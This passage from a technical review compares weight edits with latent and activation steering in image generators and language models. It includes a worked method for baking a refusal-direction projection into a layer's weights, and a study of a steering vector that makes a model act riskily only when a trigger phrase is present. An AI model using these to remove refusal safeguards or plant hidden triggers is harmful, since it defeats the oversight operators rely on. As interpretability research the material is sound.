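| Spectrum-based | thickness, rotation, head size, body-to-head proportion, vertical shift |
| Hybrid | thickness, rotation, distance between legs, body-to-head proportion, head rotation, belly size |

The hybrid method found the most effects, six from 64 directions, and Cherepkov and colleagues judged them the cleanest. Most of the directions therefore repeated an effect or had none worth naming. The researchers made these judgments themselves, whereas Voynov and Babenko recruited eleven people to rate their latent directions. The spectrum-based method found head size and vertical shift, which the hybrid missed, so Cherepkov and colleagues recommend running all three methods.

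The effects depended on layer depth. In the horse generator, changes to early layers altered the size of the whole animal or the length of its legs. Changes to intermediate layers affected the head or the thickness of the body, and changes to the layers after them altered local colours, producing white legs or greener surroundings, for example. Changes to the last layers that Cherepkov and colleagues examined altered the lighting of the whole picture. Karras and colleagues had found the same order, from shape to colour, by swapping latent codes at different layers.

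The methods also found directions in other generators, including one in BigGAN that turned summer into autumn and one for road markings in pix2pixHD, which draws street scenes from maps of labelled regions.

### Realism and side effects

Cherepkov and colleagues tested whether the edited generators still produced convincing pictures by measuring FID with 50,000 images at each of a range of strengths. They compared directions for wheel size, which all four methods had found, and matched the strengths by hand so that the largest wheels were the same size for each method. Changing one singular value gave the worst FID, and none of the other three methods was clearly the best.

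FID rose much faster as the wheels shrank than as they grew, probably because the training photographs include cars with big wheels but none without wheels. It also rose faster for shorter noses than for longer ones. So the FID curves partly measure how common an attribute is in the photographs.

To measure side effects, they averaged the squared change at each pixel over 1,600 faces and 20 edit strengths. The heatmap for nose length was brightest at the nose, with slight changes at the eyes and mouth, which a very large nose overlaps. For wheel rotation, they averaged over strengths for a single car, and only the areas around the wheels changed. These maps show where the image changed, but not whether the edit also altered other features of the nose, such as its colour.

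Weight directions also have a practical advantage for editing real photographs, because they leave a photograph's W+ code unchanged. Tov and colleagues found that moving this code often distorts the picture. Cherepkov and colleagues used weight directions to lengthen noses and enlarge wheels in real photographs represented by W+ codes. They reported that no latent shift could reproduce these effects, and the next section examines their test.

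### Concept Sliders and SliderSpace

Diffusion models lack a compact code like $w$, which makes adjustable weight directions more attractive for them. In *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), the user names an attribute and fine-tuning finds the direction. For an age slider, the user supplies a target such as "person" and the opposites "old person" and "young person". Writing $\epsilon_\theta(x,c)$ for the noise that the model predicts in a noisy image $x$ with prompt $c$, the training target is

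$$\epsilon_\theta(x,c) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x,c_-)\big).$$

A LoRA learns to produce this prediction from the plain prompt "person". After training, the weights are $W_0 + \alpha BA$, and the user adjusts the person's apparent age by changing $\alpha$.

An age slider made from one pair of prompts changed race or gender in 36% of images. Gandikota and colleagues reduced this to 10% by using many pairs that held such attributes fixed, for instance an old and a young person of the same race, and adding up their differences. Without the low-rank restriction, the figure was 19% even with the extra pairs, so the restriction also seems to help keep an edit narrow. Pairs of pictures can replace the prompts when an attribute is hard to put into words, such as the shape of an eyebrow.

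One slider made pictures look more realistic. In 80% of 250 pairs, most raters preferred the edited picture to the original. But FID improved when the researchers moved the slider the other way, towards distortion, which is another reason not to rely on the FID curves alone.

*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses the same idea to train a single LoRA that turns the lights in a scene on at positive strength and off at negative strength.

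In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) again searched for directions without specifying an attribute. They generated about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and applied principal component analysis to the pictures' CLIP representations. For each component, they trained a LoRA, or slider, to shift pictures in that direction. Finding 64 sliders took less than two hours on one graphics processor. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to name the sliders from pairs of pictures, whereas Cherepkov and colleagues had to name their directions by hand.

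SliderSpace finds structure in the pictures and then trains weight changes to match it, whereas Cherepkov and colleagues looked for structure in the effects of the weights themselves. The sliders also depend on CLIP, which may miss some styles or cultural differences. Sliders found with the prompt "person" were not limited to that prompt. They changed pictures of athletes in the same way and also worked on dogs.

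### Task vectors

A direction can also come from ordinary fine-tuning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}.$$

The edited weights are $\theta + \lambda\tau$. When $\lambda$ is 1, this is the fine-tuned model, but the vector is more useful when people subtract it or combine it with others. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting this vector from the original model cut the share to 0.8% and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing. Adding the vectors for two image-classification tasks gave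 one model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) finds that this arithmetic works only if each vector mostly affects its own task, a property it calls weight disentanglement.

However, a task may not have one permanent direction. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) made small language models forget a task and then briefly retrained them to recover it. The set of weight directions that helped recovery shifted substantially within 100 training steps. The first few recovery steps pointed largely toward the final weights, but directions measured before the model forgot the task were almost useless for recovery. A task vector therefore records one path from one set of starting weights and may work less well on a model that has since changed.

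A better score is also weak evidence that a weight change is meaningful. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made random changes to language models' weights, kept the versions that did best on a task, and let them vote on each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, which they attributed to many specialised models lying close to the original weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains from selection and voting without changing the weights. Each voter was the original model with a different fixed set of random numbers added to its scores for the next token. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random weight changes.

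### A space made of personalised models

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for weight directions across a collection of models. They fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion about 65,000 times, each time on several pictures of one synthetic person, so that a prompt such as "[v] person" produced that person. Every model used a rank-one LoRA, whose matrices together contain about 100,000 numbers. With these numbers as coordinates, each personalised model is a point in a space they call weights2weights.

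They then did to models what earlier researchers had done to latent codes. Principal component analysis reduced each point to 1,000 coefficients. Every person came with labels for attributes such as a beard or narrow eyes, so a linear classifier could find a direction $n$ for each attribute, as in InterFaceGAN. The edit is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha n.$$

The result is a new model, which draws the same person with a beard in any pose or setting that a prompt describes.

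Dravid and colleagues compared these edits with adding the attribute to the prompt and with Concept Sliders. The scores below measure how closely the edited face resembled the original person, and higher scores are better.

| Edit | Prompt | Concept Slider | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The weights2weights edits preserved identity best in all three cases, and in two of them also changed the image least, as measured by LPIPS. But they had the advantage of thousands of labelled models of faces, whereas the sliders needed only a few prompts. Dravid and colleagues also had to adapt the sliders to personalised models.

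Choosing the coefficients at random also produced believable people, whose faces were not copies of their nearest neighbours in the collection. To add a real person from one photograph, Dravid and colleagues adjusted only the coefficients, which gave an identity score of 0.64. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.43 on the same photograph and 0.69 on several pictures. Unusual faces were harder to reproduce, and the result was the closest face the space could represent.

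Directions for attributes that often occur together, such as being young and not being bald, became less entangled as the collection of models grew. In simpler cases, the method worked with far fewer models. Dravid and colleagues used 120 models of dog breeds to make a small golden retriever bigger.

Other evidence suggests that a LoRA's position in weight space reflects the images it generates. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) trained 3,360 LoRAs on paintings by 140 artists and could group the LoRAs by artist from the weights alone. But LoRAs trained on three paintings were some distance from those trained on fifteen by the same artist, so the position also reflects how the LoRA was trained.

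Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues found in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) that a few principal directions captured most of the variation within collections of models, including 500 LoRAs for the language model Mistral-7B. This extends part of the result to language models, but it doesn't show that those directions have effects anyone could name.

### The latent space of LoRAs

In November 2026, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues asked in *Adapters as Data* whether a learned space would organize these models better than principal components do. They took 8,192 of Dravid and colleagues' LoRAs and trained an autoencoder on about 5,700 of them, without using attribute labels. An encoder network turned each LoRA into a latent code, and a decoder network turned the code back into a LoRA.

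The learned space added little for editing. A direction for baldness in that space made a man's hair recede smoothly until it was gone, and the same method applied directly to the LoRA's weights gave a comparable result. Grävinghoff and colleagues also added random noise in each space, scaled to the spread of its values. At 0.75 standard deviations, most LoRAs with noise added directly to their weights drew texture instead of a face, but LoRAs decoded from noisy latent codes still drew recognisable people.

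This comparison probably favours the autoencoder, because noise added separately to every weight breaks the patterns that the LoRAs share, while the decoder has learned to reproduce them. Dravid and colleagues had already sampled believable faces without an autoencoder by varying only the principal components, so noise restricted to those components would have been a harder test.

The learned space also has drawbacks. Encoding and decoding a LoRA without any edit changes the pictures it generates by about 0.22 in LPIPS. The fitted directions are not unique, because each has 79,872 entries but was fitted to only about 5,700 examples. Grävinghoff and colleagues point out that Dravid and colleagues' 65,000 models represent only 9,256 distinct people. Near-duplicates could therefore appear in both the training and the test data and inflate some test scores. One advantage is that a single autoencoder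 could encode LoRAs of both rank one and rank two, whose weight lists differ in length, although it reproduced the rank-one LoRAs less accurately than before.

### Latent steering one level up

Moving a LoRA's latent code changes the weights of a diffusion model, but it also looks just like latent steering. Let $u$ be the code for a personalised model and $D(u)$ the full set of weights that it determines. With $z$ as the starting noise and prompt, the picture is

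$$F(u,z) = G_{D(u)}(z).$$

Changing $u$ edits the weights of the diffusion model $G$. It is also latent steering of the larger generator $F$, which includes the decoder, because $F$ has fixed weights of its own and takes $u$ as an input.

The edit applies to every picture from the personalised model, as other weight edits do. It is also limited, as latent steering is, to results that some code can produce. In weights2weights, the code $u$ has 1,000 coefficients, and no setting of them gives a model outside the space they span.

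An edit of this kind also need not be a weight-space direction in the sense defined earlier, since the same step in $u$ can change the weights differently for different people. With a nonlinear decoder, this is to be expected. It happens even in weights2weights, because the list of numbers contains the two LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$, while the model uses their product. If $b$ and $a$ are the parts of $n$ that apply to each matrix, the edited product is

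$$(B+\alpha b)(A+\alpha a) = BA + \alpha\,(Ba + bA) + \alpha^2\,ba.$$

The middle term contains $B$ and $A$, so the change depends on the person. Suppose each matrix has one entry and the edit adds 1 to each entry. If the entries are 2 and 3, their product rises from 6 to 12. If both are 1, it rises from 1 to 4.

Weights can always be treated as a code, even without a collection of models. The 64 directions that Cherepkov and colleagues searched for could become 64 sliders, with weights $\theta + \sum_k t_k\xi_k$, and the slider settings $t_k$ would form a second latent code. A service that keeps a LoRA separate and lets each user choose its strength already treats that strength as an input. Classifying an edit as a change to the weights or to a code is therefore less informative than describing what the code selects. The code $z$ selects one picture, while $u$ selects a model that can draw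 one person in many pictures.

Whether latent steering can reproduce a weight edit also depends on what counts as a latent code. If $u$ or the slider settings count, it can by definition. The question is nontrivial only for the code that the original generator takes as input.

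## Whether a latent shift can reproduce a weight edit

Weight edits would be much less useful if shifting the latent code could produce the same images. Cherepkov and colleagues searched for latent shifts that would reproduce the effects of their weight edits. Every search failed, and they argued from this that latent codes can't produce those effects.

### The search for a matching shift

They took their weight change $\xi$ for larger wheels and looked for the shift $h$ whose effect came closest to it:

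$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_z \,\lVert G_\theta(z+h) - G_{\theta+\xi}(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

For each random code $z$, this compares the picture the original weights produce from a shifted code with the picture the edited weights produce from the original code. The search adjusts $h$ to minimize the average squared difference between their pixels.

Cherepkov and colleagues ran the search in Z, in W, and in the activations that enter the edited layer. None of the three shifts properly reproduced the larger wheels. They also failed to find shifts in W+ that matched three other weight edits, which changed the width of faces, the size of horses' heads and the appearance of walls. They give example pictures as evidence but report no measure of how close each search came.

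Some weight directions have a latent counterpart. In a face generator, the same researchers compared a weight direction that opens the eyes with a GANSpace direction in W+ that also opens them. Whether a latent shift can reproduce a weight edit therefore has to be tested separately for each effect.

### One shift for every car

The search required a single $h$ to work for every car. People use latent steering this way when they apply one smile direction to every face, but it is a much stricter test than whether the original generator can draw the edited cars at all.

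A toy generator multiplies a single number $z$ by its only weight, $G_\theta(z) = \theta z$, and an edit raises the weight from 1 to 2. The original generator can produce every edited output, because the shift $h = z$ turns $z$ into $2z$, but this shift differs for each code. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the single shift that minimises the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(h-z)^2]$, is $h = 0$, which leaves every output unchanged.

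GANSpace's wrinkles direction worked differently on adults and children. Something similar could happen with cars if enlarging the wheels required a different latent shift for a car seen from the side than for one seen at an angle.

The same requirement probably explains the failure with activations, because the effect of a weight change depends on the layer's input. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that a low-rank weight change has no effect on inputs perpendicular to certain directions, which a fixed shift cannot reproduce.

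### Comparing pixels

The pixel comparison may also have led the search away from useful shifts. Suppose the wheels cover 5% of a picture, and the weight edit changes the pixels there by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the car unchanged gives an average squared error of $0.05 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0045$. A shift that enlarges the wheels perfectly but changes every other pixel by 0.07, through slightly different paint or a different road, gives $0.95 \times 0.07^2 \approx 0.0047$. The search would therefore rank the unchanged car above the one with correctly enlarged wheels.

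A search that used a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, or compared only the wheels, might therefore have found a shift that most people would accept as the same edit. But a shift that also changes the paint does not fully reproduce a weight edit that leaves the paint alone. This objection casts much more doubt on the claim that latent steering can't enlarge the wheels than on the claim that it can't do so as cleanly as a weight edit.

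### Searches that fail when a code exists

A search can also miss a code that exists. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN2, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) searched W for codes that would recreate pictures made by StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, so a matching code had to exist. The search often found only a fairly close match for the original StyleGAN's pictures, with differences especially in the backgrounds, but it recovered StyleGAN2's almost perfectly. They had trained StyleGAN2 so that steps of equal size in W changed the picture by similar amounts, which they found made searching much easier.

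Cherepkov and colleagues used StyleGAN2, so a poor search is less likely to explain their failure in W than it would be with the original StyleGAN. But the good results in finding a code for each picture don't guarantee a reliable search for one shift that works for all cars.

### Fitting one picture at a time

Wang and colleagues, who edited generators by dragging points on pictures, drastically warped one generated picture. They then searched an extended latent space for a code that would reproduce the warped picture, starting from the code of the unwarped one. The search only made the eyes bigger. When they kept the code fixed and changed the weights instead, the generator matched the warped picture.

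Here the latent shift had to work for only one picture, so the main objection to the wheel experiment does not apply. But this is a single example, and a search that starts from the original code can get stuck at a nearby partial match. Adjusting millions of weights to fit one picture is also easy, so it is more impressive that Wang and colleagues found weight updates that applied their warps to new pictures too. One update made a StyleGAN2 model generate cars with square tyres.

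Latent codes could still produce square tyres even though the training photographs presumably contain none. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, produced green faces by steering StyleGAN in W, although the training photographs contained none. StyleGAN did less well at zooming and shifting, which altered the exact geometry of objects. Likewise, in the other experiments, the effects that latent steering missed were mostly changes of shape.

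The failure on the warped picture is surprising because Abdal and colleagues had earlier used W+ to make a face generator reproduce cats and cars. According to *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020), W+ can reproduce virtually any image. But Kang, Kim and Cho found in *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (2021) that it failed to give usable codes for some images outside the generator's normal range. They could represent more of these images by replacing the codes for the early layers with a larger "base code" partway through the generator, which amounts to overwriting activations. These studies used different generators, images and search methods, so they do not establish a general limit for W+.

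If W+ can match so many single pictures, having to use the same shift for every picture is a likely reason it fails on face width and horses' heads. Even a successful match in W+ would not prove much, because W+ can fit images that the generator would never produce from an ordinary code. Karras and colleagues avoided W+ for this reason when tracing pictures to their generator.

### Reproducing a picture without reproducing the edit

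A latent code that produces the right picture can still be a poor substitute for an edited model, because W+ codes are often hard to edit further. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* reports that when the code for an image very different from the training photographs is blended with an ordinary code, the intermediate images are mostly noise.

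Wang and colleagues' edited generators did not have this problem in the examples shown. Blending two latent codes gave a smooth series of warped animals, and GANSpace directions still changed pose and colour as they had in the original model.

Weight edits also have limits, because they apply to every picture. Wang and colleagues could not make a generator warp only the left ear of each cat. The edited model changed both ears even when they hid the right half of every example during training. In a house generator, an edit meant to turn windows into hourglasses affected only a few of them. Someone editing a single picture can easily change just one ear, so neither approach can make every edit the other can.

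### How StyleGAN2 uses its latent code

The contrast between codes and weights is less sharp inside StyleGAN2, where the latent code works by rescaling the weights. At each layer, a learned matrix and bias turn $w$ into one number $s_i$ for each input channel $i$. Let $\theta_{ijk}$ be the kernel weight that connects input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ at position $k$ of the kernel. The first step, modulation, multiplies all the weights from each input channel by that channel's number:

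$$\theta'_{ijk} = s_i\,\theta_{ijk}.$$

The second step, demodulation, divides the weights that lead to each output channel by their overall size:

$$\theta''_{ijk} = \frac{\theta'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}\theta'^{\,2}_{ijk} + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the layer's inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of one, this division gives each output a standard deviation of one as well. Generators with this design are still in use. *EndoFSA* (2026) adapts one to abnormal endoscopy images with rank-constrained weight changes.

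Each car therefore gets its own version of the kernels, and moving the code changes that version. For a single picture, latent steering already changes the weights, but only in a very restricted way. *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data* (2020) describes the two steps together as multiplying the kernels by a rank-one pattern, $\eta_j s_i$, where $\eta_j$ is the factor from demodulation. In a layer with 512 input channels, the code controls about 2.4 million weights through only 512 numbers.

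Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with weights $(3,4)$ leading to the first output and $(4,3)$ to the second. A weight edit can change the first pair to $(3,0)$, which removes the second input's effect on the first output and leaves the second output unchanged. In this layer, the latent code can remove that effect only by setting the second input's scale, $s_2$, to 0, which also removes the input's effect on the second output. Rescaling the channels of other layers might still produce the same picture, so the example doesn't prove that a latent shift can't reproduce the edit's results.

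Some weight edits are exactly equivalent to latent edits. Suppose an edit multiplies every stored weight from input channel $i$ by a constant $d_i$. Then

$$s_i\,(d_i\,\theta_{ijk}) = (s_i d_i)\,\theta_{ijk},$$

so multiplying the code's numbers by $d_i$ gives the same picture for every code. Alanov, Titov and Vetrov (2022), in *HyperDomainNet*, trained edits of this form to turn a face generator towards new styles. They needed about 6,000 numbers for each style, compared with 30 million weights, and reported nearly the same range of results for styles close to the original photographs.

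A search for a fixed shift would miss this equivalence, even though it is exact, because the required shift, $(d_i - 1)s_i$, varies from picture to picture. With $d_i = 1.5$, the shift is 1 when $s_i$ is 2, and 2 when $s_i$ is 4.

### From faces to sketches, dogs and cats

The numbers $s$ from all the layers form a latent space called StyleSpace. In *StyleDomain*, Alanov, Titov and colleagues (2022) tested how much one fixed shift in this space could change the output of a generator of realistic faces. The shifted generator is $G_\theta(s(z)+\Delta s)$, with the same $\Delta s$ for every picture. A fixed shift in W+ could in principle do the same if each layer's matrix can output every combination of the numbers $s_i$ and the vectors in W+ can take any values.

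They compared the shift with fine-tuning the whole generator, using a short text or a single image to specify the new style. In the table, quality measures how well the pictures fit the style, and diversity measures how much they differ from one another. Higher is better for both.

| Target style | Quality, all weights | Quality, fixed shift | Diversity, all weights | Diversity, fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
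| Botero (text) | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| Sketch (text) | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| Disney (image) | 0.713 | 0.627 | 0.247 | 0.308 |
| Titan Erwin (image) | 0.760 | 0.672 | 0.194 | 0.296 |

For styles described in text, the shift's 6,000 numbers worked almost as well as changing 30.3 million weights. For styles taken from an image, quality was about 12% lower but the pictures were more varied. Alanov and colleagues could also set 80% of the shift's numbers to zero with little further loss.

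Turning faces into dogs or cats was harder. The next table gives the FID (lower is better) after training different parts of the generator on photographs of these animals.

| What training could change | Numbers trained | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mapping from $z$ to $w$ | 2.1 million | 208.2 | 226.1 |
| One fixed shift in StyleSpace | 6,000 | 75.8 | 22.0 |
| The mapping from $w$ to $s$ | 4.6 million | 70.1 | 27.6 |
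| The mapping from $w$ to $s$, and one block of convolutions | 5.1 million | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| All convolutions | 23.6 million | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| All weights | 30.3 million | 20.3 | 7.1 |

For dogs and cats at least, requiring a single latent shift for every picture was not the main obstacle to reproducing the weight edit, which helps answer the objection that the shift should be free to vary. Training the mapping from $z$ to $w$ allows a different shift in W for each picture, yet it gave by far the worst results. Training the mapping from $w$ to $s$ also allows the change in StyleSpace to vary, but it did little better than the fixed shift for dogs and worse for cats.

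Alanov and colleagues closed the gap by adding offsets to one block of two convolution layers, which amounted to about 2% of the size of the convolutional network. Unlike channel rescaling, these offsets can change how a layer combines its inputs for each output separately.

People who can't access a generator's weights are limited to the images its latent codes can produce. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) adapts StyleGAN2 to new kinds of pictures by training a second model to choose suitable codes while the generator's weights stay frozen. The dog and cat results suggest that this method is much more promising for related styles than for a different kind of subject.

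The StyleSpace results are consistent with the wheel experiment because they come from comparing whole sets of pictures. A fixed shift and fine-tuning can both produce good sketches without producing the same sketch from the same code. The styles that worked also mostly kept the shape of the face, whereas enlarging a wheel changes a shape.

### Weight changes for each photograph

Alaluf, Tov and colleagues (2021), in *HyperStyle*, asked the reverse question, whether changing the weights helps a generator reproduce a photograph that its codes capture badly. An encoder first finds an approximate code in W. A second network then compares the photograph with the picture from that code and predicts an offset $\Delta_{ij}$ for each pair of input and output channels:

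$$\hat\theta_{ijk} = \theta_{ijk}\,(1 + \Delta_{ij}).$$

The network repeats this several times to refine the weights. For 512 input and 512 output channels, the offsets give 262,144 separate multipliers, so unlike the latent code, they can change one connection without changing the others.

Alaluf and colleagues compared several ways of reproducing photographs of faces. Identity is a face-recognition score, and higher is better.

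| Method | What it adjusts for each photograph | Identity | LPIPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tov and colleagues' encoder | code | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Search in W+ | code | 0.78 | 0.09 | 228 |
| HyperStyle | code and weights | 0.76 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning the generator | code and weights | 0.85 | 0.09 | 56 |

HyperStyle reproduced the faces much better than the encoder did, but a long search in W+ did equally well without changing any weights. Fine-tuning the generator for each photograph preserved identity somewhat better than the W+ search, but the LPIPS distances were the same. So for ordinary faces, changing the weights made little difference to which pictures the generator could reproduce.

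The main benefits of HyperStyle were speed and easier editing. Because its code stays in W, existing directions for pose and smiling still worked well, while editing the codes from the W+ search often produced visible flaws. HyperStyle also reproduced paintings and animated characters after training only on real photographs, though the evidence is a set of examples.

### What would settle the case of the wheels

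The wheel experiment supports the claim that a weight direction can control an edit better than any fixed latent shift the researchers found. It does not show that the original generator can't produce the edited cars. The dog and cat results are stronger evidence that latent steering can't reproduce some weight changes, since even shifts that varied from picture to picture were not enough. But those edits replace the whole subject, a much larger change than resizing a wheel.

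A direct test would use LPIPS to search W for a separate code that reproduces each edited car, and run the same search on cars from the unedited generator. This is practical with StyleGAN2 because the search recovers the generator's own images almost perfectly. If the search recovered the edited cars as well as the unedited ones, the original generator could already produce them, and the weight edit would only have changed which code produces which car. If the edited cars were consistently recovered less well, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that the edit let the generator produce images it couldn't produce before.

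## When a weight change and an activation shift are the same operation

The search found no fixed shift, in either latent codes or activations, that would enlarge every car's wheels. Among activations, it tried only those entering the edited layer. For a layer's output, a short calculation shows exactly which weight changes a fixed shift can reproduce.

Most of a transformer's weights belong to layers that multiply an incoming vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and may add a bias $b$. If an edit changes both, the layer returns

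$$(W+\Delta W)h + (b+\Delta b) = (Wh+b) + \Delta W h + \Delta b.$$

The edit therefore shifts the output by $\Delta W h + \Delta b$. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes as versions of one operation. The table applies the identity to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Change | Shift in the output | Numbers to store |
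|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | $\Delta b$ | 4,096 |
| Rank-one update | $u\,(d^\top h)$ | 8,192 |
| LoRA of rank 8 | $BAh$ | 65,536 |
| Any change to $W$ | $\Delta W h$ | 16.8 million |

Adding a steering vector to a layer's output is the same as adding that vector to the layer's bias. Many current language models have no biases in these layers, so the weight edit would require adding one. This is presumably why *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a constant offset as something the weights cannot absorb.

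People usually add steering vectors to the residual stream after a whole block. In most models, adding the same vector as a bias on the block's last matrix has the same effect, because that matrix adds its output directly to the stream. For the two to be equivalent, the operator must add the vector at every token, since a bias applies at every position and can't be restricted to the end of a prompt.

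### When a rank-one update acts like a steering vector

A rank-one update $\Delta W = ud^\top$ shifts the output for an input $h$ by $u(d^\top h)$. The shift is always a multiple of $u$, but its size and sign depend on the input's component along $d$. An input perpendicular to $d$ gets no shift, and an input with a negative component along $d$ is shifted in the direction of $-u$.

Suppose $u = (4,2)$ and $d = (1,0)$. If three inputs have first entries of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, their shifts are $(8.4,4.2)$, $(7.6,3.8)$ and $(8,4)$, and a steering vector of $(8,4)$ would have almost the same effect. If the first entries are 5, 0 and 1, the average is still 2, but the shifts are $(20,10)$, $(0,0)$ and $(4,2)$, so no fixed vector comes close to all three.

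In general, if the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the fixed vector closest to the update's effect is $u(d^\top\mu)$. Its mean squared error is

$$\lVert u\rVert^2\, d^\top\Sigma d,$$

which is small when $d^\top h$ is nearly constant. In the example, the error is 0.2% of the mean squared shift for the steady inputs and 54% for the varied ones. For a weight change of any rank, the best fixed vector is $\Delta W\mu$ and the error is the trace of $\Delta W\Sigma\Delta W^\top$.

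The effect of ROME's edits is varied because ROME chooses $d$ to single out one subject. Fine-tuning has no such aim, and the algebra doesn't determine whether its effect is steady or varied.

### Building a projection into the weights

Some activation steering depends on the input and still has an exact equivalent in the weights. To suppress a concept such as refusal, people often remove a direction from the activations instead of adding a vector. If $n$ is a vector of length one and $y$ is the layer's output, the projection is

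$$y' = y - n(n^\top y).$$

It removes as much of $n$ as the output contains, so the amount varies from input to input. Substituting $y = Wh$ gives

$$y' = Wh - nn^\top Wh = (W - nn^\top W)h.$$

The new matrix $W - nn^\top W$ therefore has the same effect as the projection. The weight change is a rank-one update, with $-n$ as the column and $n^\top W$ as the row. Any bias in the layer needs the same projection.

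For example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad n = (1,0), \qquad W - nn^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1,2)$, the original matrix returns $(4,6)$ and the new one returns $(0,6)$.

Subtracting the component twice reflects the output, turning a concept into its opposite. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights can absorb both removal and reflection in language models and in the cross-attention layers of diffusion models, without adding computation at inference. More generally, *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows that a layer can absorb any change of its output from $y$ to $My + c$, by replacing $W$ with $MW$ and $b$ with $Mb + c$.

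Editing one matrix removes $n$ only from what that matrix writes to the residual stream. Anything that earlier layers wrote along $n$ bypasses the edited layer through the skip connection. Zhu and Khalili note that this connection has no weights to change. Removing $n$ from the whole stream requires projecting every matrix that writes to it, including the one that supplies the initial token vectors. A steering vector avoids this problem because the stream is a sum, and adding a constant to one term adds it to the total.

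A projection also can't introduce a concept. Reversing its sign amplifies any existing component along $n$, but a component of zero stays zero.

### Fine-tuning that mostly added a constant

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how much the effect of a trained LoRA varied in the language model Gemma 3 12B. They used training examples that only hint at a fact. In one task, the model learns the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and is then tested on whether it can name the real city. In another, it learns to choose the risky option in many situations, and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risk-taking.

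In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on one MLP matrix and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors lay close to the same line. The LoRA could have used 64 directions, but it behaved much like a rank-one update.

Wang and colleagues used absolute cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' length and sign. It shows that the shifts shared a direction $u$, but not that their size $d^\top h$ was steady. They therefore reduced the recorded shifts to one fixed vector and added it to the original model. On a task about an unnamed function, this vector reproduced much of the LoRA's effect in early layers, but it was less reliable and generalised less well than the LoRA.

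Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as the LoRAs or better on the city, function and risk tasks. But these vectors were added only at chosen tokens, such as the city's codename, so the result does not show that changing a bias would be enough.

### How a constant shift can depend on the prompt

A steering vector shifts one layer's output equally for every prompt, but its effect on the model's answer can still vary. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Although they added the vector at the last token with or without the trigger, the model followed this pattern on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

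Attention in later layers probably makes the behaviour conditional. The vector changes the last token's query, which could then match the trigger's key if the trigger is present. When Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. But neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026), Meral, Oktay and colleagues found that image generators had constant activation shifts whose effects depended on the prompt. They studied public models that other researchers had improved by reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores given to its outputs. Pictures earned higher scores for qualities such as correct spelling or the right number of objects.

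For each tuned model, Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added vectors to the output of every block, fitted so that the original's denoising predictions matched the tuned model's. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, but they could differ between early and late denoising steps and, in models that combine runs with and without the prompt, between those two runs. Across all six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in score. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they were fitted to match.

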